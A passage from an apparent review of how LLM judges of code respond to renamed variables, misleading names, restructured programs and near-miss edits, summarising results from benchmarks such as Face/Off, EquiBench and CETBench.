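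The correction probably subtracts slightly too much. Weng and colleagues used the majority verdict of the three repeats as the baseline for each case. A majority verdict varies less than the verdict of a single run, but the correction subtracts the full disagreement between single runs. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol's excess is negative.

They also report that 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's flips were "unreasonable", meaning that the verdict on a clear-cut case reversed after an equivalent rewording. But this judge flipped no more often after a rewording than it did on identical text, so we can't attribute those flips to the wording.

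Formatting errors can also inflate flip rates. Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed answers in 153 of the comparisons. Weng and colleagues excluded these from the 7.6% flip rate, but counting each one as a flip would raise the rate to 26.6%.

These percentages don't apply to judges of code, because the experiment changed the instructions and not the item under review. The same method can still be used to test those judges, and it needs only a few extra runs per program.

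### Memorised and unfamiliar text

A judge may have seen the original program during training, because the contest submissions that Moon and colleagues used come from a public collection. Its verdict might then rely improperly on memorised information about the program, and could change when an edit makes the program harder to recognise.

GPT-5.2's results in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* look a lot like this. The study takes its output-prediction questions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark of short Python functions. The researchers rewrote the functions by swapping operands or blocks, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and inserting dead code. In a separate test, they replaced the names with common ones from 50 popular Python projects. They also tried new inputs and a new prompt, which told the model to track types and consider that the code might raise an error.

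| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 99.24% | 99.24% | 97.20% |
| Rewritten functions | 76.40% | 95.79% | 87.92% |
| Renamed variables | 75.75% | 98.37% | 93.88% |
| New inputs, original functions | 79.61% | 99.36% | 96.61% |
| New prompt, original functions and inputs | 76.17% | 99.42% | 97.08% |

Renaming lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy, but this doesn't show that the model depends heavily on names, because rewriting the functions while keeping their names lowered it just as much. Nor do these two results together show that the model struggles to follow edited code. Its accuracy fell by about as much when the code stayed the same and only the input or the prompt changed, so whatever caused the drop isn't specific to edited programs.

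Faulty edits are an unlikely cause, because Gemini 3 Pro answered almost all the same renamed items correctly. GPT-5.2 may have memorised the published answers, in which case about 76% is closer to its real ability. But the new prompt kept the same functions and inputs, so memorisation would explain its effect only if the model's recall depends on the usual wording. About 4% of the answers went from right to wrong because the model now predicted an error that doesn't occur, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest.

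The original run may also have differed from the runs on the edited versions in some way unrelated to the text. The researchers used the default settings of commercial models and warn that such models can change over time. Rerunning the original benchmark alongside the edited versions would have tested this.

The new prompt also improved predictions on inputs that make the function raise an error. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error 15% of the time with the original prompt, which didn't mention errors, and 81% with the new one. So a wrong answer doesn't always mean that a model can't follow the program.

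Unfamiliarity is a separate problem from memorisation. The contest experiment used variable names of 24 random letters, which few programmers write, and a model may be less reliable on any text so unlike its training data. The execution study largely avoids this problem by using common names in the wrong context, and this renaming lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by less than a point.

### Length, useful names and faulty edits

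Program length can affect the text pull if a judge favours longer programs, and the evidence if longer programs are harder to follow. The unused functions in the contest experiment provide a rough test of length. One of them lengthened the average Python program by about 64%, but only by 19% to 22% in the other four languages, where the programs were longer to begin with. If length alone made judges more lenient, the effect should be largest in Python.

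Among the four languages in the paper's main results, Gemini 2.0 Flash's leniency increased most in Python. It accepted 6.7 percentage points more of the incorrect programs in Python, and no more than 3 points more in C++, Java or JavaScript. GPT-4o instead became stricter in Python, on both correct and incorrect programs. Length may well explain some of Gemini's leniency, but it doesn't explain how judges respond in general.

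Names can also carry real information. Suppose a judge reads quickly and relies on the name `total` to work out what a loop does, then rejects the version with `v1` because it can't tell what the variable is for. This flip is string dependence, because the names changed the verdict, and also an equivalence failure, because the judge didn't work out that the two versions behave the same. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the flip. It is more useful to ask whether the judge could follow the `v1` version if it had more time to reason.

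Finally, the edit itself may be faulty, since text substitution easily introduces errors. In one follow-up, Hao and colleagues used a script to rename variables in the models' own earlier solutions. In one problem, the script renamed the parameter `a` to `coefalpha` but also replaced the English article "a", producing "coefalpha randomly chosen point". The models often restored the article and the original variable names without comment.

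In code, a similar mistake can break the program. The execution study checked the edited program on a single input, which is enough when the question is about that input. A judge of correctness has to consider every input the task allows, so a single-input check is not enough there.

Edits that accidentally break programs should lead to more rejections, so they can't explain why judges accepted more programs after renaming. They are a more serious concern when an experiment reports extra rejections, and the usual safeguard is to check each renaming with an algorithm.

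### Why an unchanged verdict proves little

A judge that gives every program the same verdict never flips, and a less extreme judge can also look consistent without being able to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. In the experiment by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the equivalent Java rewrites of functions it had accepted. A judge that ignored the program and accepted at random 95% of the time would reject only 5% of them, so it would look four times as consistent despite having a d′ of zero.

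String dependence can even produce a steady verdict. All the versions of `sum_even` keep the function's name, so a judge that accepts any plausible loop with that name will accept the original, the neutral and misleading versions, and probably the restructured one. It meets the invariance requirement by relying on the one string that is the same in every version.

Two effects can also cancel out. Suppose random names reduce the evidence for a program from +1.0 to +0.2 but add a text pull of +0.8. The score is still +1.0 and the verdict is unchanged, although the judge now interprets the program much less accurately and most of the score comes from the names.

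A test of invariance therefore needs cases where the verdict should change. Weng and colleagues included such cases by replacing a strict safety policy with a lenient one. The five judges each changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should be. A judge that ignored the policy would have passed the rewording test perfectly and failed this one. For judges of code, near-miss programs can provide cases where the verdict should change.

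## Tests that change only names and comments

A judge may change its verdict on a renamed program because it needed the old names to follow the code, or because it takes the new names as evidence of what the code does. Separating these causes takes two renamings, one with empty labels such as `v1` and one with names taken from a different program. If the judge does as well with the empty labels as with the original names, it doesn't need the original names. If the wrong names then change its answers to ones that describe the other program, it is relying on the names.

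Shen, Xi and colleagues built this comparison into a test called Face/Off, published in September 2026. They asked models what programs do, not whether the programs are correct, so the results bear on judges only indirectly. The four main models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all date from 2024, which is old for a 2026 paper.

### Four sets of names for one program

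Face/Off changes the names in a program and leaves its syntax tree alone. The syntax tree is the structure that a compiler builds from the text, and the researchers checked that nothing in it had changed except the names. For `sum_even`, the four sets of names might look like this:

| Names | Function | Parameter | Running total | Loop variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `sum_even` | `numbers` | `total` | `x` |
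| Similar | `add_evens` | `values` | `result` | `n` |
| Neutral | `func0` | `para0` | `var0` | `var1` |
| Misleading | `longest_word` | `words` | `best` | `w` |

The similar names come from CodeBERT, a small model of code. The misleading names come from a donor, which is another program picked at random. A script assigns the donor's names by kind and order of appearance, so the donor's function name replaces the function name and its first variable name replaces the first variable name. With a donor that finds the longest word in a list, the example becomes:

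```python
def longest_word(words):
    best = 0
    for w in words:
        if w % 2 == 0:
            best += w
    return best
```

This function still adds up even numbers. Shen and colleagues did not rename anything defined outside the snippet, including library functions, because doing so could change what the code refers to.

### Worse names, worse answers

In the task closest to judging, a model decides whether a short description fits a program. The researchers paired each of 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection, once with its own description and once with an unrelated one. The table gives the percentage of true descriptions that each model accepted.

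| Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.5 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.9 | 83.7 | 75.1 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 81.0 | 73.2 | 70.7 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.5 | 69.3 | 59.5 | 39.2 |

The paper also gives 42.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo with neutral names, so that cell is uncertain. With the original names, no model accepted a false description. With misleading names, Llama 3 accepted 18% of the false descriptions and the other models accepted less than 4%.

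Neutral names made these models stricter, whereas random names made the judges in Moon and colleagues' contest experiment more lenient. The two tasks may have different default answers. A model that cannot follow the code has no basis for matching it to a description, but may well accept it as correct.

In a second task, the models completed short Python functions from the public HumanEval benchmark, and the researchers ran unit tests on the completed functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 86.2% with the original names, 89.4% with neutral names and 57.5% with misleading ones. GPT-4o-mini solved 88.2% with the original names, 83.9% with neutral names and 73.2% with misleading ones. It did worse with similar names (76.4%) than with neutral ones, possibly because a near-synonym has its own associations.

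These drops are partly reasonable because the models received the signature and the first lines of the body but not the problem description, so they had to guess what the function was for. A function called `longest_word` that starts with `best = 0` could continue in many ways, and its name is legitimate evidence about which one the author intended. A judge has the task description and the whole program, so it needs to guess much less.

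A third task was searching for a program by its description. The score is 100 if the right program always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second. OpenAI's text-embedding-3 scored 91.5 with the original names, 72.2 with neutral names and 47.2 with misleading ones.

Models also wrote one-sentence summaries, which the researchers scored by word overlap with a human-written description. Every model scored lower with every new set of names, but this score is a weak test of understanding because getting the topic right is evidently enough to earn most of it. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the words and symbols in each program, GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell from 18.8 to 15.0, about the same as with neutral names and intact code.

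The researchers also hid the outside names. They added a line that assigned, for example, a library function to a new neutral name, then used that name in the rest of the snippet. As a control, they added similar lines that did nothing. These lines alone lowered accuracy in the matching task by 14 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and by less than a point for the other three models. Allowing for this effect, hiding the outside names lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 4 points.

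### Do the answers move towards the donor?

Accuracy could fall simply because the models no longer have the old names to rely on. To test whether they rely on the new names instead, Shen and colleagues gave each model a program and two descriptions, one of that program and one of the donor that supplied the new names, and asked which fitted the program.

| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
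|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

GPT-4o-mini chose the right description as often with neutral names as with the original ones. When the names came from a different program, it chose that program's description in almost a quarter of cases. The model didn't need helpful names to identify the same code, so these errors point to dependence on incidental text.

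GPT-3.5-turbo shows both causes. It lost 11 points when the names became neutral, so it couldn't work out what some programs did without helpful names. It lost another 29 points when the names became misleading. These two losses don't measure the two causes separately, because a model that can't follow the code has little to go on except the names. Its weak understanding of the code therefore probably added to the second loss.

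This argument has a gap, because with only two options every mistake counts as a move towards the donor, even if the model was guessing. To fall to 76% by guessing, GPT-4o-mini would have had to guess on about 47% of the programs, although it guessed on practically none when the names were `func0` and `var0`. That seems unlikely, but misleading names could conceivably be more confusing than meaningless ones. Using names from a third program, whose description isn't among the options, would have settled the question, because they would be just as confusing but would not favour either answer.

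The summaries provide some of this evidence. With misleading names, the models' summaries were closer to the donor's description than to a random one, though still closest to the right one. Some of the overlap may be harmless, because a model can accurately describe the loop above as adding the even `words` to `best`, and a word-overlap score would still rate that summary as closer to the donor's description.

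One completion by GPT-3.5-turbo is harder to attribute to other causes. The original function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, starting with the mean on its first line. The model completed it correctly with the original names and with neutral ones. With the donor's names, the function became `even_odd_count` and its first line became `even_count = sum(num) / len(num)`. The model then overwrote the mean stored in `even_count` and wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference. The researchers chose this single example, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

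GPT-4o-mini's 98.98% on the two-description test with neutral names also shows only that it could tell roughly what each program was about. The descriptions belonged to unrelated programs, and the code still contained outside names. A call to a library function for downloading web pages, for example, reveals the topic whatever the variables are called. A judge needs a much more exact understanding to tell `x % 2 == 0` from `x % 2 == 1`.

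### When the code itself gives the answer

Descriptions and summaries are partly about what the programmer intended, and names are good evidence of that. Shen and colleagues therefore added a task in which names shouldn't matter. The model had to choose the type of one variable, such as integer or list, from 15 labels. They selected 317 variables whose type follows from the nearby code, taken from 217 Python projects. In `sum_even`, for instance, `total = 0` and `total += x` show that `total` is a number whatever its name.

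They changed only the name of the variable in question, either to a neutral label or to a real name that usually goes with a different type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Neutral | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

Accuracy changed by −3.2 to +2.2 points compared with the original names, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with neutral ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it were following the names.

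The models didn't rely on names alone, and names had little effect when a few lines of code contained the answer. But this test also changed less than the others did, because every other name in the program stayed the same. The smaller effect could come from the clearer evidence, the smaller change, or both. Judging a program usually requires combining many lines, which makes it more like the harder tasks.

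### Telling or training models to ignore names

If models follow misleading names only because they don't expect them, a warning should help. Shen and colleagues tried two changes to the summarisation prompt. One added examples of programs with altered names, paired with the right answers. The other told the model that the names might have been altered and instructed it to rewrite the program with neutral names before summarising it.

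Several scores with misleading names rose, while those with the original names hardly changed. GPT-3.5-turbo had scored 12.8 with misleading names and no warning. Its best result with misleading names came close to the 14.1 it scored with similar names, but stayed below the 15.0 it scored when the researchers supplied neutral names themselves.

A model that had renamed everything correctly and then relied only on the renamed version should have reached that score. The model tested may have made renaming mistakes, or the misleading names may have kept influencing it because they were still in the prompt. Using a conventional program to rename the variables before the model sees them avoids both problems.

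The researchers also retrained three small models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B) to write summaries. They trained one version of each model on ordinary programs, one on programs with neutral names, and one on an equal mix of the two.

| Model | Training programs | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | ordinary | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| CodeBERT | neutral names | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
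| CodeBERT | mixed | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| CodeT5 | ordinary | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| CodeT5 | neutral names | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| CodeT5 | mixed | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | ordinary | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | neutral names | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | mixed | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training on neutral names cut the gap between scores with original and misleading names roughly in half, but partly by lowering scores on the original programs. The mixed training improved scores with neutral names just as much, but raised scores with misleading names by less than a point. A model can evidently learn to manage without names and still follow wrong ones.

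### Names as labels to keep track of

Misleading names aren't always the most harmful. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the output of 96 contest solutions from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They used neutral names, long strings of look-alike characters, words from an unrelated field such as medicine, and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over five runs.

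| Model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Unrelated | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Look-alike names reduced performance the most for all four models, and misleading names had almost no effect on GPT-4o. If the models had been relying on the meaning of the names, misleading names should have had the largest effect. The models seem to have needed a way to tell the variables apart while working through the program. Losing track of a variable is a failure to work out what the program does, so these drops look more like failures to recognise equivalence than like reliance on what the names mean.

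The pattern is less clear on 37 longer programs from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes. Qwen3-Coder did worst with misleading names and GPT-4o with neutral ones. Each program accounts for almost 3 percentage points, so this isn't strong evidence either way.

Memorisation may explain some of the drop in scores. Le and colleagues gave the models new inputs and counted how often they still answered with the output for the published input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. The original names apparently helped it recall published answers, so renaming can lower a score without affecting the model's ability to follow code.

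The same researchers had models summarise programs and GPT-4o grade the summaries. After renaming, GPT-4o's own score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. It recognised one class as a Minesweeper game before renaming, but afterwards only described changes to a grid, line by line. On the contest programs, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names in those programs typically have two characters, compared with eight in the classes, so renaming removed little information. Results from contest programs, including those of Moon and colleagues, may therefore understate how much judges depend on names in ordinary software.

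### Types without names

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes names even more thoroughly. Its benchmark, TF-Bench, has 188 functions from the standard library of the strictly typed language Haskell. Given a function and the types of everything it calls, the model has to work out the function's own type. A second version of the benchmark replaces all the words but leaves the steps to the answer unchanged. For example, `Bool`, the type of true-or-false values, becomes `T1`, and a function called `break` becomes `f1`.

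Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy without names, at 55.9%, down from 90.4% with them. Among newer models, GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 52.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 89.7% to 53.0%, although technical problems with Claude at the time may have affected its results.

These drops are much larger than in Face/Off's type task, where the models had to name the type of one variable and still had the rest of the text. Memory probably explains much of them, because Haskell's standard library is old and public, and a model may already know the type of `break`. TF-Bench has no misleading names, so it doesn't test whether a model would follow them.

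Its most useful result for judges concerns extended reasoning, an option that makes a model think at length before it answers. The researchers could switch this option on and off in three models.

| Model | Extended reasoning | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 87.8% | 46.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | on | 90.4% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 78.2% | 30.3% |
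| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 83.5% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | off | 80.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | on | 86.7% | 44.2% |

Reasoning helped more when the names were removed, especially for Gemini. Some of the failures without names therefore occurred because the models had not reasoned enough to work out the type. However, scores with names had less room to rise, which exaggerates the difference.

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code, scored 8 points higher than the base model when names were present and 4 points lower without them. We would expect this if the extra training had taught it which names usually go with which types. DeepSeek's coding model improved both with and without names, so the pattern isn't general.

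### Familiar symbols with new meanings

The oldest of these experiments has the clearest evidence of direction. Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub in December 2022 and put a line before each one that swaps two built-in functions. After such a line, correct code looks wrong:

```python
min, max = max, min

def largest(numbers):
    return min(numbers)
```

In this test, `min` and `max` are swapped, so `min` returns the largest number and `max` the smallest. The researchers showed chat models the correct program and one that ignored the swap, and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 chose the correct program less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models between 10% and 18%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so these models must have favoured the usual names.

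They also measured which version other models assigned a higher probability as a continuation. Every model favoured the wrong one, and larger models in the GPT-3 and OPT families did so more strongly. This is less surprising, because the measure favours common code and the correct code is very unusual. Choosing between two programs is closer to what a judge does.

Newer models handle a similar problem much better. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models short programs in a small C-like language, along with formal rules defining every symbol, and asked for the final value of each variable. In one version, the rules swap familiar meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". In another, characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols, but the operations stay the same. The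 first version corresponds to misleading names and the second to neutral ones.

| Model | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77% | 48% | 2% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

QwQ, an open model trained to reason, could apply the rules to symbols it had hardly ever seen, but it almost never succeeded when `+` meant subtraction. The comparison isn't perfect, because swapping the meanings also changes the computation. For example, a loop that ran five times may no longer run at all. But Gemini scored 98% on the swapped programs, so they aren't especially hard to execute.

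Asking Llama to work step by step made it four times as accurate with unfamiliar symbols but didn't help with swapped ones. Longer reasoning can therefore fix a failure to follow the code without reducing the influence of familiar text. GPT-5-mini and the models more accurate than it were mostly unaffected by that influence, so this limit isn't inherent in language models.

QwQ's 7% also depended on how the researchers wrote the rules. When they used a different notation for the same meanings, QwQ solved 71% of the swapped programs. This suggests that QwQ could apply the new meanings but often didn't.

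Gemini is not fully resistant either. On automatically generated programs, typically about 800 lines long, its accuracy was 69% with the usual symbols, 47% with unfamiliar ones and 39% with swapped meanings. Most of the drop occurs with unfamiliar symbols, so the main difficulty on programs this long seems to be keeping track of the rules. The familiar meanings seem to interfere as well, but less.

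### From comprehension to verdicts

None of these experiments asked a model whether a program fulfils a task. A judge knows the task in advance, so misleading names can have different effects. Names from a donor program would suggest that a correct program solves some other problem, which should lead to more rejections. Names that fit the task could make a near-miss program look right and lead to more acceptances. Moon and colleagues used random letters, which don't suggest any particular program, so their renaming can't show whether the meaning of names influences judges.

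The comment "correct code" states a verdict, so adding it tests whether judges move in the direction the text suggests. All six LLM judges did so on Python programs. Names may matter less to the best models now, since renaming barely affected Gemini 3 Pro in the execution study.

A model's answers also don't show how it reached them. A model that chooses the donor's description may have failed to work out what the code does, or it may have worked it out and then followed the names anyway. The second explanation seems to fit the judge whose rationale identified the bug in the power-strip program but who still accepted the program. However, a written rationale may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

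Anyone repeating Face/Off on judges would also have to deal with function names, which are often the only names that must stay unchanged in a judging task. When Shen and colleagues replaced a single name in each program, the summary score fell to 16.8 for the function's name, 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable. Replacing the function's name had the largest effect even though it appeared only about once per program.

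## Tests that change the structure or the behaviour and keep the names

An experimenter can test whether a judge recognises the same behaviour in a differently structured program, which renaming can't show, by rewriting the structure and keeping the names and the behaviour. The verdict should stay the same. The complementary test changes the behaviour but keeps nearly all of the text, so the verdict should change.

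### Two edits to `sum_even`

The restructured version of `sum_even` replaced the loop with a generator, which removed the variable `total`. Unrolling the loop is a rewrite that keeps every name. The function now handles the last number after the loop instead of inside it:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers) - 1:
        x = numbers[i]
        if x % 2 == 0:
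            total += x
        i += 1
    if len(numbers) > i:
        x = numbers[i]
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
    return total
```

This version returns the same result as the original for every list of integers, including the empty list. The near-miss program also keeps every name but adds up the odd numbers. Three hypothetical judges show why both edits are needed.

| Judge | Original | Unrolled | Near-miss |
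|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the names | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Rejects loops it can't follow | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Works out the behaviour | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Test writers can make near-misses harder to spot. If they change `len(numbers) > i` to `len(numbers) >= i` in the unrolled version, the function stops with an error on the empty list but still works on every other list.

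A near-miss is easier to verify than a rewrite, because a single input that gives a different result shows that the near-miss is wrong, while a correct rewrite has to match the original program on every input. Researchers usually settle for running the rewrite on the available tests.

### Comparing two programs and judging each one alone

Most experiments of this kind show a model both programs and ask whether they are equivalent, which measures explicit recognition. A judge that sees one program at a time needs to reach consistent verdicts on equivalent programs, and a model can do either of these without the other.

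A model given the original `sum_even` and the version with neutral names can match the two line by line and detect that only the names differ, without working out what the loop computes. Given the neutral version alone, it has no original to compare, so it may fail to track `v1` and reject the program, even though it recognised the two versions as equivalent.

The opposite can happen with the loop and the generator. A model may accept both separately because each adds up the even numbers, but label them inequivalent when given them together because they look so different.

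A judge can be consistent on incorrect programs even if they aren't equivalent. It should reject both a function that adds up the odd numbers and one that always returns 0, though they do different things. Judging correct programs consistently is closer to recognising equivalence. If a judge works out that two programs both fulfil the task, and the task allows only one output for each input, it has in effect shown that the programs agree on every input the task allows.

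The pair benchmarks below all measure explicit recognition, an ability that a judge could use, but they can't measure the judge's flip rate.

### Heavily restructured programs

In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models released by January 2025 on 2,400 pairs of programs. The pairs fall into six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs.

For the C category, the researchers generated random programs and removed a piece of code from each. Removing dead code, which has no effect, gave an equivalent pair, and removing live code gave an inequivalent one. For CUDA, a language for graphics processors, a compiler produced equivalent pairs by organising the same computation in different ways, and the inequivalent pairs came from different computations. The assembly pairs, written in the x86-64 instruction set that most PCs use, came from an optimiser that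 searches for faster instruction sequences. A pair counted as equivalent if the optimiser could prove that the two programs were equivalent, and as inequivalent if they gave different results on a test.

The other three categories use Python contest submissions that differ in algorithm, variable names or both. In the algorithm category, two accepted solutions to a problem count as equivalent, and an accepted solution and a rejected one count as inequivalent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

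| Category | Mean of 17 models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code (C) | 47.9 | 43.2 | 38.5 | 52.2 | 68.8 |
| CUDA | 52.4 | 49.5 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 59.0 |
| Assembly | 65.8 | 65.2 | 70.0 | 78.2 | 84.5 |
| Algorithm | 67.3 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 79.8 | 84.2 |
| Renaming | 76.4 | 87.0 | 78.0 | 91.5 | 88.2 |
| Algorithm and renaming | 67.0 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 78.0 | 83.2 |

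Renaming was the easiest category on average. Pairs of programs that differed in both names and algorithm were no harder than pairs that differed only in algorithm, although the programs in the combined category were also shorter. This fits the line-by-line explanation, because a model that sees both programs can discount the names. Renaming may still affect a judge that sees only one program.

On CUDA and assembly, the models tended to call equivalent programs inequivalent. The next table splits their accuracy by type of pair.

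| Type of pair | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, equivalent | 8.5 | 28.0 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| CUDA, inequivalent | 93.0 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 90.5 |
| Assembly, equivalent | 44.0 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Assembly, inequivalent | 94.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the restructuring, which makes equivalent programs look very different. But the CUDA programs average over 400 lines, and models that couldn't follow them and answered "no" by default would produce much the same results. The assembly results are more informative because those programs average only 14 lines. o3-mini almost never accepted an inequivalent assembly pair but missed 30% of the equivalent ones. Assembly code stores values in registers with fixed names such as `rax`, so misleading variable names can't explain these errors.

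The standard prompt asked for only a yes or no. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its overall accuracy from 65.0% to 62.5%, while giving it four worked examples raised it to 66.5%. The models trained to reason at length did best, so the kind of reasoning a model does seems to matter more than whether the prompt asks for it.

*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) later repeated part of this test with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model scored 91% on the same renaming pairs and 82% on the same algorithm pairs, about the same as o3-mini. On the paper's new set of contest solutions, o4-mini recognised 80% of the equivalent Python pairs and 93% of the inequivalent ones.

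On harder problems, o4-mini made more errors of both kinds. It called 83% of equivalent same-language pairs equivalent on the easiest problems but 54% on the hardest, while the figure for inequivalent pairs rose from 5.5% to 33%. A preference for answering "no" would have lowered both figures. The model was also more likely to call two programs equivalent if their text and structure were similar, even after the researchers controlled for the true answer, problem difficulty, programming language and program length. Resemblance itself therefore has some influence on the model's answers when both programs are in the prompt.

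Some of these errors are noise. When Sun and colleagues ran o4-mini three times on 900 pairs, it changed its answer at least once on 18% of them. They then gave 81 pairs that it had repeatedly got wrong to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both solved the same 19 pairs, and both failed on another 24. These figures aren't error rates for the newer models, because the researchers chose the pairs based on o4-mini's mistakes. Problems with the benchmark's labels also accounted for 17 of the 72 errors that remained after a prompt for step-by-step reasoning.

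### Small edits that break a program

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2025) introduces SeqCoBench, a benchmark that pairs Python programs with edited copies. It uses over 20 types of edit, some of which preserve the program's behaviour while others change it. The programs come from MBPP, a public collection of short exercises whose unit tests help to check the edits, according to the paper's 2024 preprint. The models did hardly better than scores based on matching text, either as released or after fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task).

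SeqCoBench is too easy for newer models. When Sun and colleagues tested o4-mini on a sample of 500 program pairs, it scored 97%. The programs in the sample averaged fewer than eight lines.

CETBench goes further by applying several edits in a row. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *CETBench*, started from pairs of Python contest solutions and applied between one and five random edits to each pair. They used seven types of edit:

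- swapping the branches of an `if` statement
- exchanging `for` and `while` loops
- rewriting a condition
- renaming variables
- inverting a true-or-false variable
- reordering statements
- storing part of an expression in a new variable

Each type of edit has a preserving form and a breaking form. For example, negating a condition and swapping the two branches preserves the behaviour, while negating the condition alone breaks it. The researchers ran the contest's tests to confirm that the preserving edits did not change the behaviour. This check was worthwhile, because the paper's printed example of a preserving `if` swap does change it. When `a < b`, the original prints "A" and the rewritten version prints "B".

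The clearest near-miss test starts with two copies of a correct program and edits one or both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these pairs.

| Model | Preserving edits | Breaking edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0 | 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-Coder called almost every pair equivalent, including pairs of solutions to different problems, so its 99.5% is weak evidence that it can recognise equivalence. Mistral got about 90% of those unrelated pairs right but missed almost every breaking edit. It could apparently tell whether two programs shared a topic or looked alike, but not whether a changed line affected behaviour.

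Oza and colleagues report a large drop in accuracy after simple edits. Almost all of it comes from edits that break the program. GPT-4o recognised 73.0% of pairs of independently written correct solutions as equivalent before any behaviour-preserving edits and 71.8% after them. Models in CETBench mostly failed the near-miss test, whereas those in EquiBench mostly failed to recognise restructured programs as equivalent. This is probably because the edits in CETBench are much smaller than a compiler's reorganisation of a whole program.

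Step-by-step reasoning didn't help GPT-4o here either. It detected 65.5% of the breaking edits to identical programs when asked to reason first and 81.0% when it had to answer immediately. It may have summarised each program's purpose and missed the changed line.

GPT-4o's results on the hardest problems illustrate how a model can explicitly recognise equivalence without much understanding of the programs. When given two independently written correct solutions, it called them equivalent only about 10% of the time. When given a program and an edited copy, it recognised 91% of the edits that preserved behaviour and 72% of those that broke it. These programs are just as hard to understand, but the model only had to check the lines that differed, which a judge that sees one program can't do.

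These percentages are less precise than the number of pairs suggests, because Oza and colleagues made the thousands of test pairs at the lowest difficulty from just eight contest problems.

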